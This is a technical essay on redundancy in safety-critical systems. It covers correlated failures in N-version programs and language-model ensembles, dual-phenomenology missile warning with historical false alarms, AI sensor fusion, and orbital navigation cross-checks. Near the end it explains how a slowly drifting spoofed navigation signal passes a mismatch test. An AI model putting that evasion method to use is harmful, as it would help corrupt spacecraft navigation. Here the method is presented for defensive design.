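Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with a simplified missile-defence task. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that examined radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

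Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at any one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson concluded that the specification did not cause errors like this. Programs from different universities also shared failures, which suggests that some parts of the task were hard for everybody.

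The experiment was limited to one task and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use language models to write, run and correct programs. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Out of one million cases, there were 429 in which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the errors came from two similar conditions in the specification. Many of the agents calculated the circle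 that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two are not always the same. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped. The 17,296 possible groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the single-program total, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one outlier. Shared errors were harder to remove. Even the worst groups failed only 419 times, but voting could not get below that number when two members had the same bug.

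*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a broader test of programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. The figure fell below 30 percent when all the programs in a group came from one model. Varying the model helped more than varying the programming language or the wording of the request.

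### Several AI models

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers the system combines by averaging or voting. The easiest way to make one is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. A designer can also vary the training data, the structure of the network or the supplier. Suppose three models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, the figure is 94 percent, and if all the errors are shared, it stays at 90 percent.

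The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who selects the three best models may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if each comes from a different supplier.

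A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong often outvoted those that were right because they tended to choose the same wrong option.

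High confidence does not necessarily rule out these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 46 science questions and found that they sometimes gave the same wrong answer, even when asked repeatedly. The comparison was small and exploratory, but a system that acts whenever several models agree with high confidence could act on a shared wrong answer.

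None of these studies tested models that detect missile launches or track satellites, so their percentages don't apply to those systems. Language models can choose among several wrong answers, but a detector that only decides whether an object is approaching has one possible wrong answer for each image, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. A designer therefore needs to know how often both are wrong about the same images.

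Redundant models will probably share some errors. For example, pose estimation networks trained on the same simulated images may all perform poorly on images of the real spacecraft. Training one network on images from another source would probably add more useful diversity than changing its random starting weights.

An adversary can deliberately make several models fail on the same input. The altered radar images described earlier misled detectors of different designs. Researchers have repeatedly found the same effect with ordinary photographs, where an image built to fool one model often fools others, though less reliably. Attackers who have copies of several models, or good imitations of them, can also search for an input that fools them all. An ensemble may make the attack harder, but it should not count as protection until testers have attacked the whole group.

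Disagreement within an ensemble is still useful. If the three models in the invented case give different answers, the operators have a reason to defer the decision and request more data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all have made the same mistake.

### Measuring diversity

A designer can measure how much channels overlap by giving them the same tests and recording which ones each channel fails. Nogueira and colleagues start with the number of shared failures expected by chance. If one channel fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, that number is F₁ × F₂ ÷ T.

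If two detectors each misjudge 50 of 1,000 test images and their errors are independent, they should share about 2.5 errors on average. If testers instead find 20 shared errors, the detectors fail together eight times as often as chance would predict, even though each is right 95 percent of the time. Ron and colleagues measure this overlap with a correlation called phi, which is 1 when two channels fail on exactly the same inputs and near 0 when their failures are unrelated. In this example, phi is about 0.37.

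Nogueira and colleagues use another measure, redundancy effectiveness, because a manager can't tell from a correlation whether the extra channel is worth buying. Redundancy effectiveness is the improvement that voting achieves divided by the improvement it would achieve if failures were independent. A value near 1 means that the group delivers nearly all the benefit the simple formula predicts. The 43 and 44 percent figures in their study are values of this measure.

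Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to estimate overlap without waiting for failures. They used a file-compression program on pairs of texts from 38 language models. If two texts compress well together, they share patterns, and the models that wrote them may work in similar ways. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on separate tests, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. When similarity was judged by the meaning of the texts, a more familiar method, similar and different pairs had almost the same score.

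All of these measures depend on which tests are used. If some images are difficult for any detector, two unrelated detectors will both fail on them, and their errors will look correlated. These shared failures are still a risk if such images are common in operation. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately so that difficult cases didn't dominate the result. They also inspected the programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same underlying cause, which a statistical comparison alone would have missed.

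Very reliable channels are also hard to assess because they produce few failures to compare. In the coding-agent experiment, Ron and colleagues could not calculate phi for 615 of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages because at least one program in each of those pairs never failed. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. A designer without enough failure data can repeat the calculation for a range of shared-failure rates, as in the table above, and check whether the system would still be acceptable at the highest rate.

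### What redundancy costs

Every extra channel on a satellite adds mass, uses power and produces heat. Wang notes that onboard computing already has strict limits on size, weight, power and cost. Suppose one onboard computer has a mass of 4 kilograms and uses 20 watts. Running three in parallel adds 8 kilograms and 40 watts, before counting the voter and cables. In a low orbit with 35 minutes of darkness, those 40 watts would drain about 23 extra watt-hours from the battery on each orbit. A cold spare avoids most of the extra power use, and running the extra models on the ground avoids the mass as well, but the satellite then depends on its link to the ground.

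Designers under these limits sometimes give up protection inside each channel. The engineers of the Ariane units aimed to use at most 80 percent of the processor's capacity, which was one reason they did not protect every number conversion from errors. They judged that the value that later caused the failure had a large safety margin.

Complexity is harder to budget for. If each of three channels has a 1 percent chance of failing, there is almost a 3 percent chance that at least one will, so operators have more faults to diagnose even though the system fails less often. Knight and Leveson mention that the added components can make a system less reliable overall. Separately trained models also need separate data, tests and updates. If operators save effort by updating every model at once from the same new dataset, they may bring back the common-cause failure that the extra models were meant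 to prevent.

NASA accepts that full redundancy isn't always practical. If a spacecraft can restart or repair its software before a failure becomes catastrophic, NASA counts it as failure tolerant. This approach can suit a satellite that has hours to recover, but not one that must avoid a collision within minutes.

### Infrared pairs and parallel ground sites

The American missile-warning system shows how same-kind redundancy works in practice. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 document from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The document describes the military's backup arrangements in unusual detail, though Hayes notes that later rules may have replaced it and that the older warning satellites it covers have since been retired.

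For missiles aimed at forces in a particular region, the instruction requires stereo infrared coverage of the entire area before operators may rate the warning sensors "green". Stereo coverage means that two infrared satellites can see the same missile from different angles. One satellite gives only a direction to the heat source, while two lines of sight allow the system to calculate a position. If one satellite fails, the other can still detect a launch, but the system loses some of its ability to locate the missile, so the second satellite is a spare only for detection.

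Two fixed ground sites can process the satellite data at the same time. Both can send reports, but only one is "prime" at any moment, and the other is the backup. The system also sends messages over several communication paths, including a fast one for peacetime and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack.

This creates a risk of counting one report twice. Software at the receiving centre deletes the duplicate when the same message arrives by a second path. The instruction also defines a "double release", in which one site reports a single missile under two track numbers. The site must cancel one of them immediately. An AI that combines reports would need the same safeguards, or it could treat two copies of one observation as independent evidence.

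The backups also share parts. Regional warning and warning of nuclear attack on North America use some of the same satellites and ground sites, and Hayes warns that a technical fault, bad data or a cyberattack in these shared systems could affect both. The instruction includes a plan for the loss of both main processing sites, with special rules for reporting by voice.

A second infrared satellite can expose some false alarms. Sunlight reflected towards one satellite, for example, may miss the other. But Hayes points out that the sensors can also detect hot sources such as jet afterburners, and a second satellite with a clear view would detect the same heat.

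## Confirming missile warnings with a second kind of sensor

Afterburners and reflected sunlight can cause false alarms on an infrared satellite, but they should not affect a radar in the same way because a radar does not respond to heat. Dual phenomenology uses this difference by requiring both sensors to detect a missile. However, the second report takes time to arrive, and it can't help if something corrupts the warning between the sensors and the commanders.

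### How long confirmation takes

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the American system after a series of false alarms. Infrared satellites detected a burning motor shortly after launch, and the system compared the motor's signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

The radars detect a missile later because their signals travel in nearly straight lines and cannot reach it until it climbs above the horizon. They then measure its position repeatedly, which lets a computer work out where the missile is heading.

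The table combines the senators' account with figures from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

| Missile | Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental | Satellites detect the launch | 25 to 30 minutes before impact | National Security Archive |
| Intercontinental | Radar detects the missile | About 15 minutes before impact | National Security Archive |
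| Intercontinental | Impact | About 30 minutes after launch | Hart and Goldwater |
| Submarine-launched | Satellites detect the launch | Shortly after launch | Hart and Goldwater |
| Submarine-launched | Radar detects the missile | Within minutes of launch | Hart and Goldwater |

By these figures, radar would confirm an intercontinental missile roughly 10 to 15 minutes after the satellite alert, when up to half of the flight is over. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives similar numbers for the Soviet Union, where radars offered up to 15 minutes of warning and satellites perhaps 30. All these figures are for Cold War equipment. Newer radars may detect smaller objects, but the horizon still limits their range.

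The delay also affects how staff should interpret the lack of a radar detection. Five minutes after an intercontinental launch, the missile may still be below the radar's horizon, so the lack of a detection is not evidence against an attack, but after twenty minutes it is strong evidence against one. Software that combines data from the two sensors needs to account for the time since launch.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

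The Strategic Command instruction of 26 September 2011 that sets the rules for infrared pairs also describes how staff handle a warning. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request in November 2018, and Hayes, its director, published his analysis in July 2026. Newer rules may have superseded the instruction, but he considers its main design still relevant.

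The instruction divides the work into three steps. Detection means distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using details such as the event's location and direction to judge whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer or by voice. According to the instruction, staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them.

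A second kind of sensor mainly strengthens detection. It also helps with discrimination, because a radar track helps predict more accurately where the missile will land. It does not improve notification, which depends on computers and communication lines.

In peacetime, the instruction also requires operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing a button twice. This prevents accidental releases but does not independently confirm the warning, because the same operator acts twice on the same data. A site commander may drop the second action in a crisis.

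The instruction also defines ratings for how much of a threat area each type of sensor covers. Red means less than 25 percent, yellow means 25 to 74.9 percent, and green means 75 percent or more. Staff use the infrared and radar ratings to judge how well the system can provide dual phenomenology against intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles.

Infrared satellites and radars can each have a green coverage rating and still leave large areas where one cannot confirm the other's warning. Suppose the satellites cover 75 percent of an area and the radars also cover 75 percent. If their gaps do not overlap, both cover only half of the area, and a second kind of sensor could not confirm a launch from the other half. A reviewer should therefore ask how much of the area both kinds of sensor cover. Stereo infrared coverage does not answer this question, because it involves two sensors of the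 same kind.

### The sensors in service now

The Space Force retired the last Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. The program launched its first satellite in 1970 and its last in 2007, as Albon reported, so the design was older than much of the hardware.

The programme's immediate successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, has six satellites in geostationary orbit and four sensors in highly elliptical orbits, according to Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*. The Space Force expects to launch the first next-generation satellite in the coming months. It also plans warning satellites in medium orbit, but MeriTalk's *Space Force Pushes Back Launch of First MEO Missile Warning Satellites* reported in July 2025 that the first launch had slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027.

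All of these satellites rely on infrared sensors. Spreading them across more orbits makes the layer harder to destroy and reduces gaps in coverage, but confirmation from a second physical effect still has to come from radars on the ground. As of 2011, the instruction listed early-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, along with an older radar for characterising attacks.

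All of these radars also track objects in space, and the ones in California, Greenland and Britain supply missile tracks to the missile defence system. Losing one radar could therefore weaken several missions and leave satellite warnings without radar confirmation in the area it covered.

### What a second report is worth

Missile attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much a second sensor helps.

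Let p be the prior, meaning the probability of an attack before any sensor reports one. Let d be the probability that a channel detects a real attack, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm when there is none. After one report, the probability that the attack is real is

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When two independent channels both report an attack, d² replaces d and f² replaces f. Suppose p is one in a million, d is 99 percent and f is 0.1 percent. If the system checks for an attack a billion times, 1,000 of those checks would coincide with a real one.

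| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel reports an attack | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Both report, with independent errors | 980 | About 1,000 | 50 percent |
| Both report, with 1 percent of false alarms shared | 980 | About 11,000 | 8 percent |
| One reports, but the other should have detected it and did not | 10 | About 999,000 | 0.001 percent |

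The second report raises the probability of a real attack from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent, so the warning is still as likely to be false as real. Even that figure assumes that the two channels produce false alarms independently. If 1 percent of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, that cause produces 10,000 double false alarms, ten times as many as coincidence would, and the probability of a real attack falls to about 8 percent.

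False warnings from infrared and radar sensors can have the same cause, even though the sensors rely on different physical effects. For example, the same ground computer may process both reports, or the same test program may generate false data for both. To find these shared causes, a reviewer has to trace each channel from the sensor to the commander's screen.

Requiring any two channels to agree also lowers detection. Here it falls from 99 percent to about 98 percent, roughly doubling the number of missed attacks.

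The last row of the table shows how confirmation usually works in practice. If one channel reports an attack and the other is working, has a clear view and detects nothing, the probability of a real attack drops to about one in 100,000. This check works even if staff aren't certain the second channel is right, as long as it had a fair chance of detecting the missile.

These results depend heavily on the prior, which nobody can measure. In a severe crisis, a commander might put it at one in a thousand. With the same sensors, one report would then imply a probability of about 50 percent and two independent reports about 99.9 percent, so the same false alarm would be far more convincing.

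According to Hart and Goldwater, missile warning staff held 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. They held another 3,703 on routine matters, and none of the conferences turned out to concern an attack.

### False data that bypassed the sensors

On 9 November 1979, more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles appeared on the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Jimmy Carter, traces the alarm to a test scenario that had entered the live warning display.

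The staff could check the display against two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars. Both were working normally, and neither showed an attack. Officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, received critical data directly from the sensors, so they noticed within a minute that it conflicted with the display. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the early-warning radars.

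Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officials had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data first appeared to NORAD's assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

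The cause may have been more complicated than someone loading the wrong tape, which is the explanation many accounts give. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that after four months investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that NORAD then built a facility for testing software away from the operational computers.

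The next failure occurred even later in the warning chain. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch, but the duty controller soon ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

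The display then showed intercontinental missiles, and a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones. Pentagon staff called a conference to evaluate the data, then a more senior one to assess the threat. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the second conference also triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The second conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

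The cause was a faulty chip in equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The satellites, the radars and NORAD's analysis were all correct. The error arose afterwards, so comparing the two sensors inside NORAD would not have caught it.

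The staff recognised the error because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, and neither source showed a launch. The false numbers also followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. The direct check was weaker for intercontinental missiles because data from the radars that would detect them went only to NORAD. The other posts could check the satellite data themselves but had to ask NORAD about those radars.

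On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same computer configuration to find the fault, the false messages returned. Strategic Air Command crews started their engines again. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but the senators do not include it in their count.

The repairs changed how warnings were passed on more than how missiles were detected. NORAD added checks that outgoing messages matched the data that went into them, added a display of what it was sending to others, and stopped putting missile counts in its line-test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* told Carter that a permanent secure telephone line between the centres would let staff override false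 computer warnings more quickly.

In both years, dual phenomenology helped because people could get the sensor data by a path that avoided the fault. If an AI tool summarised the attack on a single screen, people would still need a way to get the sensor data without going through the tool. A commander who received only the summary would have no other data that could reveal an error in the software or the message.

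The controllers had handled false data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They worried that searching for the fault could distract staff from the attack. An adversary might try to create this situation, and staff who had just dismissed one set of warnings might be slow to believe the next.

### When a sensor itself is wrong

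Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the centre that validated satellite warnings. The system then reported four more launches.

Forden and colleagues believe that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The satellite viewed the base at a shallow angle, which was supposed to suppress natural background light, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up to produce such a reflection. This explanation is a reconstruction and has not been confirmed.

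The Soviet Union also had a ring of warning radars, but they could not yet provide a useful check because missiles from Montana would not have risen above their horizon until about 15 minutes after launch. Forden and colleagues do not describe radar evidence playing a part in Petrov's decision. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and took no action. He may not have been the only safeguard, since the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, which seems to have been phoning him for information.

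Petrov was right, but he relied on a judgement about American strategy that would have failed against a small opening strike or an accidental launch. A second kind of sensor would have checked whether the missiles existed, whatever the attacker's plan. That check would also have taken about half of the available time.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit to view the same missile fields from another angle, so that at least one satellite would be free of reflections at any moment. This was a sensible fix for the suspected cause, but, like the American infrared pairs, it would not help against a real source of heat.

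Radars also produce false warnings. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast misidentified part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, with news of a launch off Oregon. He later wondered how he should have used "the remaining four or five minutes". Infrared satellites can expose this kind of radar error because a falling rocket body has no burning motor, so they would detect no launch.

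### When the rocket is real

Two sensors can both correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it, and for several minutes they could not rule out that it was a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, although accounts differ on how seriously Russian leaders took it. The alert ended when the Russians determined that the rocket was not heading for their territory.

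A second sensor would have been of limited use. The satellites that Forden and colleagues describe were meant to watch American missile fields, so they were probably poorly placed to observe a launch from Norway. They could still have shown that no missiles had left those fields. But an infrared satellite with a clear view of the Norwegian coast would have detected a real rocket motor and so confirmed the alarm.

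On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. The sensors had detected a real missile, but its range of possible paths included an impact in the United States, so American officials called a threat assessment conference.

A second sensor can therefore confirm that an object exists and how it is moving, but not who launched it or why. In the 2011 instruction's terms, answering those questions is a problem of discrimination rather than detection, and the useful evidence is the rocket's path and any advance notice of the launch. The instruction has a category for research rockets whose detection is unexpected but possible. In the two-channel calculation, a harmless rocket would count as a shared false alarm because both channels would report it.

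A model trained to recognise launches could make this problem worse if its designers evaluated it only on whether a launch took place. Its high confidence that a rocket had launched might be correct and well calibrated, but an operator might read that confidence score as the probability of an attack. The display should keep the two probabilities separate.

### Merging the sensors with AI

In dual phenomenology, each kind of sensor normally produces a separate report, and a person or a fixed rule compares them. In early fusion, one model combines measurements from both kinds of sensor before either produces a report. Early fusion can find a missile that is too faint for either sensor to detect reliably on its own.

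As a hypothetical example, suppose each sensor's reading fluctuates randomly around zero when there is no missile. The fluctuations follow a normal distribution, and one unit is their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size. An alarm level of 3.09 units then gives each sensor a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A faint missile raises each sensor's average reading by 2.2 units, so one sensor alone detects it about 19 percent of the time.

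A fusion program can add the two readings and divide by the square root of two, which keeps the noise at one unit. The missile raises the combined score by an average of 3.1 units, so the program detects it 51 percent of the time, still with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If both readings had to exceed the original alarm level separately, the system would detect the missile only 3.5 percent of the time.

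That last comparison is a little unfair, because the stricter rule would also raise a false alarm only once in a million checks. If the designer lowered both alarm levels until the overall false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent again, the system would detect the faint missile about 40 percent of the time. Fusion would still detect it more often, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose there is no missile, but sunlight raises the infrared reading to 5 units while the radar reading stays at zero. The fused score is 5 divided by the square root of two, or about 3.5 units, which is enough for an alarm. If each sensor had to exceed an alarm level separately, the radar's zero reading would prevent this false alarm.

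A more sophisticated model could learn that a strong infrared signal without a radar echo is suspicious. But it would need realistic examples of every such disagreement, and its designers would have to simulate the attacks because there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Timing also complicates the training, because a missing radar echo is normal early in the flight and suspicious later. And since one model handles both sensors, a software fault or a backdoor could affect all the evidence at once.

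Fusion can also reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep the system working when a sensor fails, and speed up detection and response, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an assessment published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. Dual phenomenology gives up some of these benefits in exchange for a separate confirmation. Richter and Tom worry that operators with only minutes to respond may trust a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two independent assessments.

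### An assessment of Chinese practice

Richter and Tom apply this concern to China, which has built both large warning radars and infrared satellites. The US Defense Department assesses that these sensors are meant to let China launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first nuclear strike detonates. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom judge that it likely lacks a rule that both kinds of sensor must confirm an attack.

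Part of Richter and Tom's argument concerns speed. A 2015 Chinese defence white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response, and the 2020 edition of a leading military textbook required rapid response from nuclear forces but said very little about false alarms. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections and that American military analysts had different concerns.

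Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published methods for fusing measurements from several sensors into one judgement about a ballistic missile, some of which use neural networks. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom conclude that China may prefer better software to political or procedural rules that would slow its response.

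Richter and Tom also present evidence that Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Chinese military researchers have studied how to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

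This evidence supports a concern more than a firm conclusion. Technical papers on fusion show what researchers are working on, but not what an officer must confirm before alerting the leadership. China could use fused data for tracking and still require separate reports for warning. The lack of a published rule is also weak evidence, because states keep these procedures secret. Only part of the American instruction became public, seven years after Strategic Command issued it, and only through a legal request. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot assess with high confidence whether China requires dual phenomenology.

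They also point to a limit that applies to other countries. An infrared satellite may be unable to provide one of the two reports for cruise missiles and bombers, because these have much weaker infrared signatures than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable ballistic paths. Hayes also doubts that the American warning system can keep up with cruise missiles and drones. Richter and Tom believe that China tracks such weapons mainly to intercept them, not to trigger a nuclear counterstrike.

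Their assessment names several signs that would suggest China keeps the channels independent, including evidence that fused results are only advisory, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion by political leaders of false alarms. The first two also describe a workable design for any country. A fused model could search for faint missiles and direct sensors towards them, while separate infrared and radar programs each produced a report that staff could trace to its original measurements.

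The fused result must not count as one of the two confirmations, because the infrared program and the fused model may both report an attack in response to the same flash of sunlight. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its fusion software to provide a record of data sources. To preserve dual phenomenology, that record would also have to show whether the radar detected the object, failed to detect it or had not yet had a chance to.

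## Cross-checking navigation and tracking of objects in orbit

Satellite operators usually know that an object exists and need to know exactly where it is and where it is going, whereas staff who compare infrared and radar reports want to know whether there is a missile. The numbers compared in satellite operators' cross-checks never match perfectly, so operators need a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be ordinary error.

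### What each source measures

A spacecraft predicts its own movement with an orbit model and corrects the prediction with its sensors. Ground operators do much the same for other objects, using radars, telescopes and radio receivers.

| Source | What it provides | How it can fail | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation, such as GPS | The spacecraft's position, speed and time | Jamming, false signals or a biased receiver | Radio signals from outside |
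| Star tracker | Orientation, from a camera image of the stars | The Earth or Sun blocks the view, or too few bright stars are visible | A stored star map |
| Gyroscope | Rate of rotation | Small errors build up, and fast rotation exceeds its range | Regular correction, usually by the star tracker |
| Ranging by radar or laser | Distance to the ground or another object | A missing or misleading echo | An estimate of orientation, to turn distance into position |
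| Orbit model | Predicted position and speed | Errors grow with time, or the model omits a thruster firing | The clock and the last good measurements |
| Ground radar | An object's distance, direction and speed along the beam | Weak echoes from small or distant objects | The clock and the object catalogue |
| Telescope | An object's direction | Cloud, daylight or the Earth's shadow | The clock and the object catalogue |
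| Radio receiver | The frequency, and sometimes the direction, of a satellite's transmissions | The satellite is silent, or the signal comes from another one | Records of each satellite's frequencies |

Sources that fail in different ways may still depend on the same clock. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometres a second, so a clock error of a hundredth of a second puts the orbit model's prediction off by about 75 metres. If the spacecraft sets its clock by satellite navigation, a false signal could corrupt both the measured position and the prediction. On the ground, a radar and a telescope with the same clock error could agree on the wrong position.

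The catalogue creates a similar problem because operators use it both to point their sensors and to identify what they find. If it mislabels two satellites that are close together, the radar and the telescope may both track the right object under the wrong name.

### When a mismatch is too large

The standard test compares a new measurement with the value predicted from the state estimate. Let ν be the mismatch, which is the measurement minus the prediction. Let S be the expected spread of that mismatch, expressed as a variance, the square of its typical size. The test calculates

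d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

Navigation software can check a single measurement by squaring its difference from the prediction and dividing by the variance expected for that difference. Suppose a spacecraft's navigation receiver gives a position 60 metres from the prediction along one axis. The prediction has a typical error of 9 metres and the receiver has one of 12 metres. If these errors are independent, the expected variance is 9² + 12², or 225, and the result is 60² ÷ 225, or 16. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of healthy measurements give a result below 6.63, so software using that threshold rejects this one.

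When several measurements arrive together, ν is a list of mismatches and S is a matrix, a table that also records which errors tend to occur together. νᵀ is the list written as a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The 99 percent limit rises to 9.21 for two measurements and 11.34 for three. The matrix accounts for the fact that a prediction can be much more accurate in one direction than another. For example, if the expected spread is 100 metres along the orbit and 10 metres across it, a 60-metre mismatch gives a d² of 0.36 along the orbit but 36 across it.

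A 99 percent limit also rejects 1 percent of healthy measurements. With one measurement a minute, that is about 14 false rejections a day, so a single rejection is a reason to measure again. A rejection also doesn't show whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong. A third independent source could identify which one is wrong, as in a majority vote among computers.

The result is reliable only if S is accurate. If the software in the example used a spread of 30 metres, the same mismatch would give a d² of 4 and pass. If it used 5 metres, the test would reject about 39 percent of normal readings. Designers should check S carefully when a neural network supplies the measurement, because the network's stated uncertainty may be poorly calibrated.

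### Slow drift and false navigation signals

The test would detect a false signal that suddenly moves a satellite's apparent position by 60 metres, but it can miss a slow drift because the software keeps adjusting its prediction to follow the false readings.

The adjustment depends on the gain, the share of each mismatch that the software adds to its estimate. With the typical errors above, the best gain is 81 ÷ 225, or 36 percent. Suppose an attacker shifts the apparent position by another 3.6 metres at each reading. The estimate follows, and the mismatch settles at 10 metres, because 36 percent of 10 metres equals the 3.6-metre shift. Without random noise, d² is then only 0.44. After 100 readings, the false position is 360 metres from the true one, and the estimate is off by about 350 metres.

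A reference kept out of the blended estimate can reveal this drift. For example, a second orbit prediction could start from an earlier trusted position and ignore satellite navigation. After 100 readings, it would differ from the false position by about 360 metres. Even if the prediction's uncertainty had raised the expected spread to 100 metres, d² would be about 13. But the prediction becomes less accurate with time, so operators must eventually renew it from another source, such as ranging from the ground. An attacker who shifts the false position slowly enough could also keep the difference within the prediction's growing uncertainty.

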